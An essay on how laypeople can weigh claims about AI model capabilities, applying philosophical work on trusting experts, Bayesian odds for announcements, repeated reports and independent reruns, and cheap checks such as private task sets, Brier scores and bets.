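Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient whose doctors disagree shouldn't read up a little and make their own diagnosis, because that diagnosis would be cruder than either doctor's. By the same reasoning, nobody should settle a claim about GPT-6 Astra by asking a free chatbot five questions.

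He allows some exceptions. A layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, acts in bad faith or gives in to pressure from colleagues. Bias matters less among experts, because they can test one another's arguments whatever the motive. The exception for experts with an interest in the outcome covers a great many capability claims, since the people who know a frontier model best usually work for the company that sells it.

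Hardwig also holds that B's reasons are not evidence that the claim is true. They show only that A knows what A is talking about. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this and counts B's good reason to trust A as evidence for the claim itself. In 2015 Moretti, in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, supported the same conclusion with a theorem about probability. Let E be the fact that an evaluator vouches for a claim C, and K the possibility that she has good evidence for it. If E makes K more likely, K makes C more likely, and E doesn't count against C once K is settled either way, then

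$$P(C \mid E) > P(C)$$

For example, a reader might think that claim C is 90% likely to be true if the evaluator has good evidence and 40% likely if she doesn't. Before she speaks, the reader thinks there is a 20% chance that she has good evidence, so the probability of C is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 50%. If her statement raises the chance that she has good evidence to 80%, the probability of C rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80%.

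Moretti leaves out predictions that help to make themselves true, as when a famous economist's warning makes share prices fall. A forecast that AI will soon do most office work might be such a prediction, because it could attract the investment that makes it happen, but a statement about what a model can do today is not.

The objection is sound, at least for ordinary purposes. It also makes Hardwig's position more useful, because a reader who treats testimony as evidence can ask how strong that evidence is. Hardwig himself thought that when even the best experts disagree, a layperson can only suspend judgement or choose on non-rational grounds.

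### Choosing between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful. He lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between two experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests, and their track records.

A novice usually can't judge an expert's arguments directly, but may be able to see who answers objections and who ignores them. In the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, a reader who knew nothing about language models could see that the Apple team answered the objection about output limits with a specific count and dropped the puzzles that had no solution. Goldman warns that quick, polished replies are poor signs of knowledge, because a good debater can give them without knowing the subject.

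Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks this problem ruins the criterion. A well-prepared debater will look better than a real expert who isn't skilled at debate, so the novice learns only who argues well. Lawsen's reply to the Apple paper supports Levy's view, since the reply contained errors but still convinced many readers.

Credentials help when they match the claim. When GPT-5 was said to have solved ten Erdős problems, the expert to trust was Thomas Bloom, who kept the list of such problems, rather than Kevin Weil, a vice-president of OpenAI. A mathematician who can vouch for a proof may still know little about how often the model fails. Goldman adds that a whole profession can have impressive credentials but doubtful expertise, and cites a critique of mental health professionals. AI evaluation is a much younger field with no settled qualification.

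An expert's interests are often easier to find out. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have sponsored studies only of their most promising drugs, so the difference doesn't prove that they distorted anything. But if 95% of company-sponsored reports avoid an unfavourable conclusion, a reader learns very little from one more such report, and much more from a rare unfavourable one.

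The same test applies to everyone else who comments on a model. A competitor gains if readers think the model is weak, and a well-known sceptic may have a long-standing reputation to protect. Evaluators often depend on the developer for access, even if they take no payment.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. In his example, an astronomer predicts an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people can't check the calculation, but anyone there that day can see whether the sun goes dark. After several correct predictions, a novice can reasonably trust the astronomer without learning astronomy.

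Some capability claims become easier to check with time. Few people could judge in April 2026 whether a language model could build sophisticated exploits, but by October outsiders could watch a downloadable model do it. Readers can then use a company's record on earlier claims to judge its new ones, but only when the claims are of the same kind. A company that reports its model's exam scores accurately may still understate how much help the model had with a discovery.

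Levy objects that these criteria work only for someone who already trusts the right people, though he doesn't deny that people use them or that they often work. A reader who prefers METR's figures to a company's probably does so because people they trust speak well of METR. If those people were wrong, the criteria would lead the reader further from the truth.

That is a fair description of how most people choose, and Goldman's list can't help someone whose trusted sources are all bad. The objection matters less where a novice can check a plain fact, such as who a report says paid for or ran a test, or whether a prediction came true by its stated date.

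### Ten reports of one press release

Readers can easily count how many experts agree, but the count overstates the evidence when the experts all rely on the same source. For example, if ten newspapers report that a model can do a day's programming, but all ten took this from the same press release and would have printed it whether or not it was true, they amount to one source.

Goldman proves this with conditional probabilities. Let A be the company's announcement of a claim C, and R a newspaper's report of it. Together they favour the claim by the ratio

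$$\frac{P(A, R \mid C)}{P(A, R \mid \text{not } C)} = \frac{P(A \mid C)}{P(A \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(R \mid A, C)}{P(R \mid A, \text{not } C)}$$

The last fraction measures how much the newspaper's report adds to the company's announcement. If the newspaper prints 80% of the company's true announcements and 80% of its false ones, the fraction is 0.8 divided by 0.8, which is 1, and the report adds no evidence. The same is true whenever the newspaper is as likely to print a false announcement as a true one.

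If a journalist calls two outside specialists and drops the story if they object, her report is some evidence for the claim. If she would print 80% of true announcements and 40% of false ones, her report doubles the odds that the claim is true.

*When experts disagree* (Coady, 2006) objects that Goldman's principle isn't true in general, and gives a qualified defence of siding with the view that more experts hold. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* discusses a related objection from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. In Barnett's example, a student, Chad, copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If Chad first considered whether Beth was good at logic, his copying is some evidence that she is. Similarly, if an experienced reporter who ignores most press releases chooses to print one, that choice is some evidence that the release is credible.

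Given these objections, it is wrong to assume that every repetition is worthless, but ten repetitions still aren't equal to ten tests. Barnett suggests asking whether one could have predicted the agreement. A reader who already knows that a newspaper will repeat whatever the company announces learns nothing new from seeing it do so.

Testers can also depend on each other without copying. In another of Barnett's examples, one person judges the sex of a chicken from its head movements, while millions of people judge it from its walk. Both methods are right 90% of the time. The lone judge thinks a certain chicken is female, and the millions think it is male. If nobody misapplies a method, the chance that it's male is only 50%, because the millions have in effect carried out one test. Similarly, if a hundred groups run the same software benchmark, its faulty tasks affect all their results, even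 if none of the groups has spoken to the developer.

Judging whether testers are independent takes more knowledge than counting them. Levy points out that scientists constantly have to rely on one another, and that only a specialist can tell healthy reliance from groupthink. A layperson can at least check whether the second tester wrote new tasks, used a different harness and graded the answers without the developer's help.

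### An update with invented numbers

A reader can combine such evidence by multiplying odds. For example, a reader might start with odds of 1 to 1 that a company's agent can repair ordinary faults in business software. The company then announces that the agent can. If the company would make this announcement 90% of the time when the claim is true and 30% of the time when it is false, the announcement is three times as likely if the claim is true. Multiplying the starting odds by three gives 3 to 1, or a 75% probability.

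Next, an outside group tests the agent on its own tasks, with its own harness and graders. It has a 90% chance of confirming a true claim and a 10% chance of wrongly confirming a false one, so a confirmation is nine times likelier if the claim is true. The odds rise to

$$1 \times 3 \times 9 = 27$$

to 1, and the probability is 27/28, or about 96%.

The result changes if the group reuses the company's tasks and settings. In half the cases where the claim is false, the fault might lie in the company's test, for instance because the agent could find the answers in its files. A rerun would then repeat the mistake and confirm the claim 90% of the time. In the other half, it would still confirm the claim only 10% of the time. The overall chance of confirming a false claim is then the average, 50%. The ratio falls from 9 to 1.8, and the probability that the claim is true reaches only 84%.

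| What the reader learns | Multiply the odds by | New odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The company announces the claim | 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Then ten newspapers repeat it without checking | 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Or a rerun with the company's tasks and settings confirms it | 1.8 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
| Or an independent rerun confirms it | 9 | 27 to 1 | 96% |
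| Or an independent rerun fails to confirm it | 1/9 | 1 to 3 | 25% |

Someone who mistakenly counted each of the ten newspapers as an independent source, three times as likely to report a true claim as a false one, would multiply the odds that the claim is true by 59,049 (3^10) and feel almost certain.

The last row assumes a skilled tester. A less skilled one might fail to confirm a true claim half the time. If the same tester also fails to confirm 90% of false claims, a failure lowers the probability that the claim is true only from 75% to about 63%.

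Checking a narrower claim, such as a score of 60% on a named test in a named harness, requires rerunning the test with the company's own settings.

### Are model releases advertising?

The ratio of 3 for the company's announcement depends on how often companies make false announcements, and people disagree sharply about that. Some sceptics argue that everything a company publishes with a new model is advertising. The company has already spent billions of dollars and may attract billions more with the release, so they expect it to choose results that make the model look good, even if nothing it publishes is false. They are most suspicious of models that the public can't use. A company preparing to sell shares could announce a brilliant, dangerous model that isn't ready, and nobody outside could disprove the claim.

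Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview turned bugs in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 72% of attempts, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The test used an imitation of the browser without some of its important defences, and the model nearly always relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those bugs, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%. Commentators who repeated only the 72% figure made the model seem much more capable than the tests showed.

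Defenders have three main replies. The first is that companies eventually release most models, and paying customers then find out whether the claims were true. This should discourage a company from falsely claiming an ability that thousands of programmers will look for within months. The check is weaker if the released version differs from the announced one, as with o3, or if the claim concerns how the company obtained a result, which customers can't test.

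They also point to disclosures that run against a company's interest. Anthropic itself published the 4.4% figure, which is the critics' best evidence. Developers have also admitted to training mistakes that outsiders would have struggled to find. And companies rarely try to sell a product by telling business customers that it may be extremely dangerous.

A company's warning that its model is too powerful to release is weaker evidence of candour than it looks, because it also advertises the model's power. An admission that lowers a headline figure is much better evidence, because the company gains little from it except a reputation for honesty. A limitation disclosed in the technical appendix of a release therefore usually deserves more trust than the number in the first paragraph.

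The third reply is that sceptics should meet the standard they set for others. Ever since language models appeared, prominent researchers have announced fundamental limits on them with great confidence, and later models overcame many of those limits. This doesn't prove the next such claim wrong, but a reader who discounts companies' claims because of their record should do the same with sceptics' claims.

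The dispute matters most before anyone else has tested the model. A reader who thinks companies announce false claims 60% as often as they would true ones gets a ratio of about 1.7 and a probability of about 63%. Someone who gives the announcement no weight stays at 50%. After a successful independent rerun, these two readers reach 94% and 90%, while the reader who started with a ratio of 3 reaches 96%.

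### How earlier claims and doubts turned out

Some claims failed as soon as outsiders could examine them, including Llama 4 Maverick's second place on Chatbot Arena and Weil's post about the Erdős problems. Others held up, including claims about Mythos Preview's hacking skills, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem and the larger developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond.

These cases can't show how often claims are honest, since there are few of them and several became famous because something went wrong. But they do suggest what to look for. The claims that failed were either about a version nobody else had or relied on a word, such as "unsolved," that the company hadn't checked.

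Doubts have a mixed record too. The programmer Goedecke recalls in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good* that most people thought GPT-5 was weak when it came out. Three months later, a version of it had become his preferred model for programming with agents. He also notes that Gary Marcus had taken GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's model each as proof that progress had stalled. Benchmark scores kept rising after each release, though Marcus could reply that he meant something other than scores. Marcus was right, however, that Lawsen's paper did not convincingly rebut Apple's.

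In these few cases, doubts about a particular claim did better than forecasts that progress was about to stop. Bloom needed to know only his own list of problems, whereas someone who predicts that progress will stop has to be right about research that hasn't happened yet.

### Checks that cost little

Goedecke is sceptical of quick tests of new models, such as word puzzles or drawing a pelican on a bicycle. Strong models sometimes fail trick questions, and it's hard to say what a slightly better drawing shows about a model's ability. He prefers to give a model a problem he is already working on and compare its solution with his own. This takes time, because someone has to have worked on the problem to tell whether the answer is any good.

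A private set of tasks spreads the effort of testing over many releases. An accountant could keep twenty finished jobs, with the correct results, and give them to each new model under the same conditions. The tasks shouldn't appear online, and the accountant should remove clients' details and stop the provider from training on the conversations. A few of the jobs should be too hard for current models, so that later models have room to score higher. With twenty tasks and a score near 60%, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points, so one or two extra successes are very weak evidence of improvement.

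Such a set stops being useful once the model is better at the tasks than the person who owns the set. Goedecke compares that person to a weak chess player who would lose to a computer from the early 1980s. Chess programs have improved enormously since then, but to that player they have all seemed equally unbeatable. Tasks with answers that are hard to find but easy to check stay useful for longer.

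People can also write down predictions before the evidence arrives, with a date, a probability and a rule for deciding the outcome. A simple way to mark them is the Brier score, the average of

$$(p - o)^2$$

where p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who gives five claims a 10% chance each, and sees four of them come true, scores 0.65. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. A written record also stops people from remembering that they expected the result all along.

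A bet makes being wrong cost money. If an enthusiast thinks a claim is 75% likely and a sceptic thinks it's 25% likely, each expects to gain $25 from a $50 bet at even odds. Someone who claims to be nearly certain but refuses such a bet may be less sure than they sound, although many people just dislike gambling. The two have to agree on how to settle the bet, and an independent evaluator's published test is a better basis than either person's judgment. The result of one bet is weak evidence of who understands AI better, since even a forecaster whose 75% estimates are well calibrated will be wrong on a quarter of them.

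The easiest check is to wait. Within a few months, customers have used the model, evaluators have tested it and an open model may have matched it. But the answer may come too late to be useful. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and had released GPT-6.2 by November, so anyone who waited four months for a settled opinion of GPT-5.6 got it after a newer model was out.

How long to wait depends on what the delay could cost. If a precaution costs c and would prevent a loss of L if the claim is true, it is worth taking whenever the probability of the claim is above

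$$\frac{c}{L}$$

If a hospital could prevent a $200,000 break-in by spending $10,000 on faster security updates, the spending is worthwhile when the chance of a break-in without them is above 5%. Its managers didn't need to believe Anthropic's April announcement about Mythos to start work. If they had waited for outsiders to show such attacks with a public model, they would have started in October, when criminals could download the same model.
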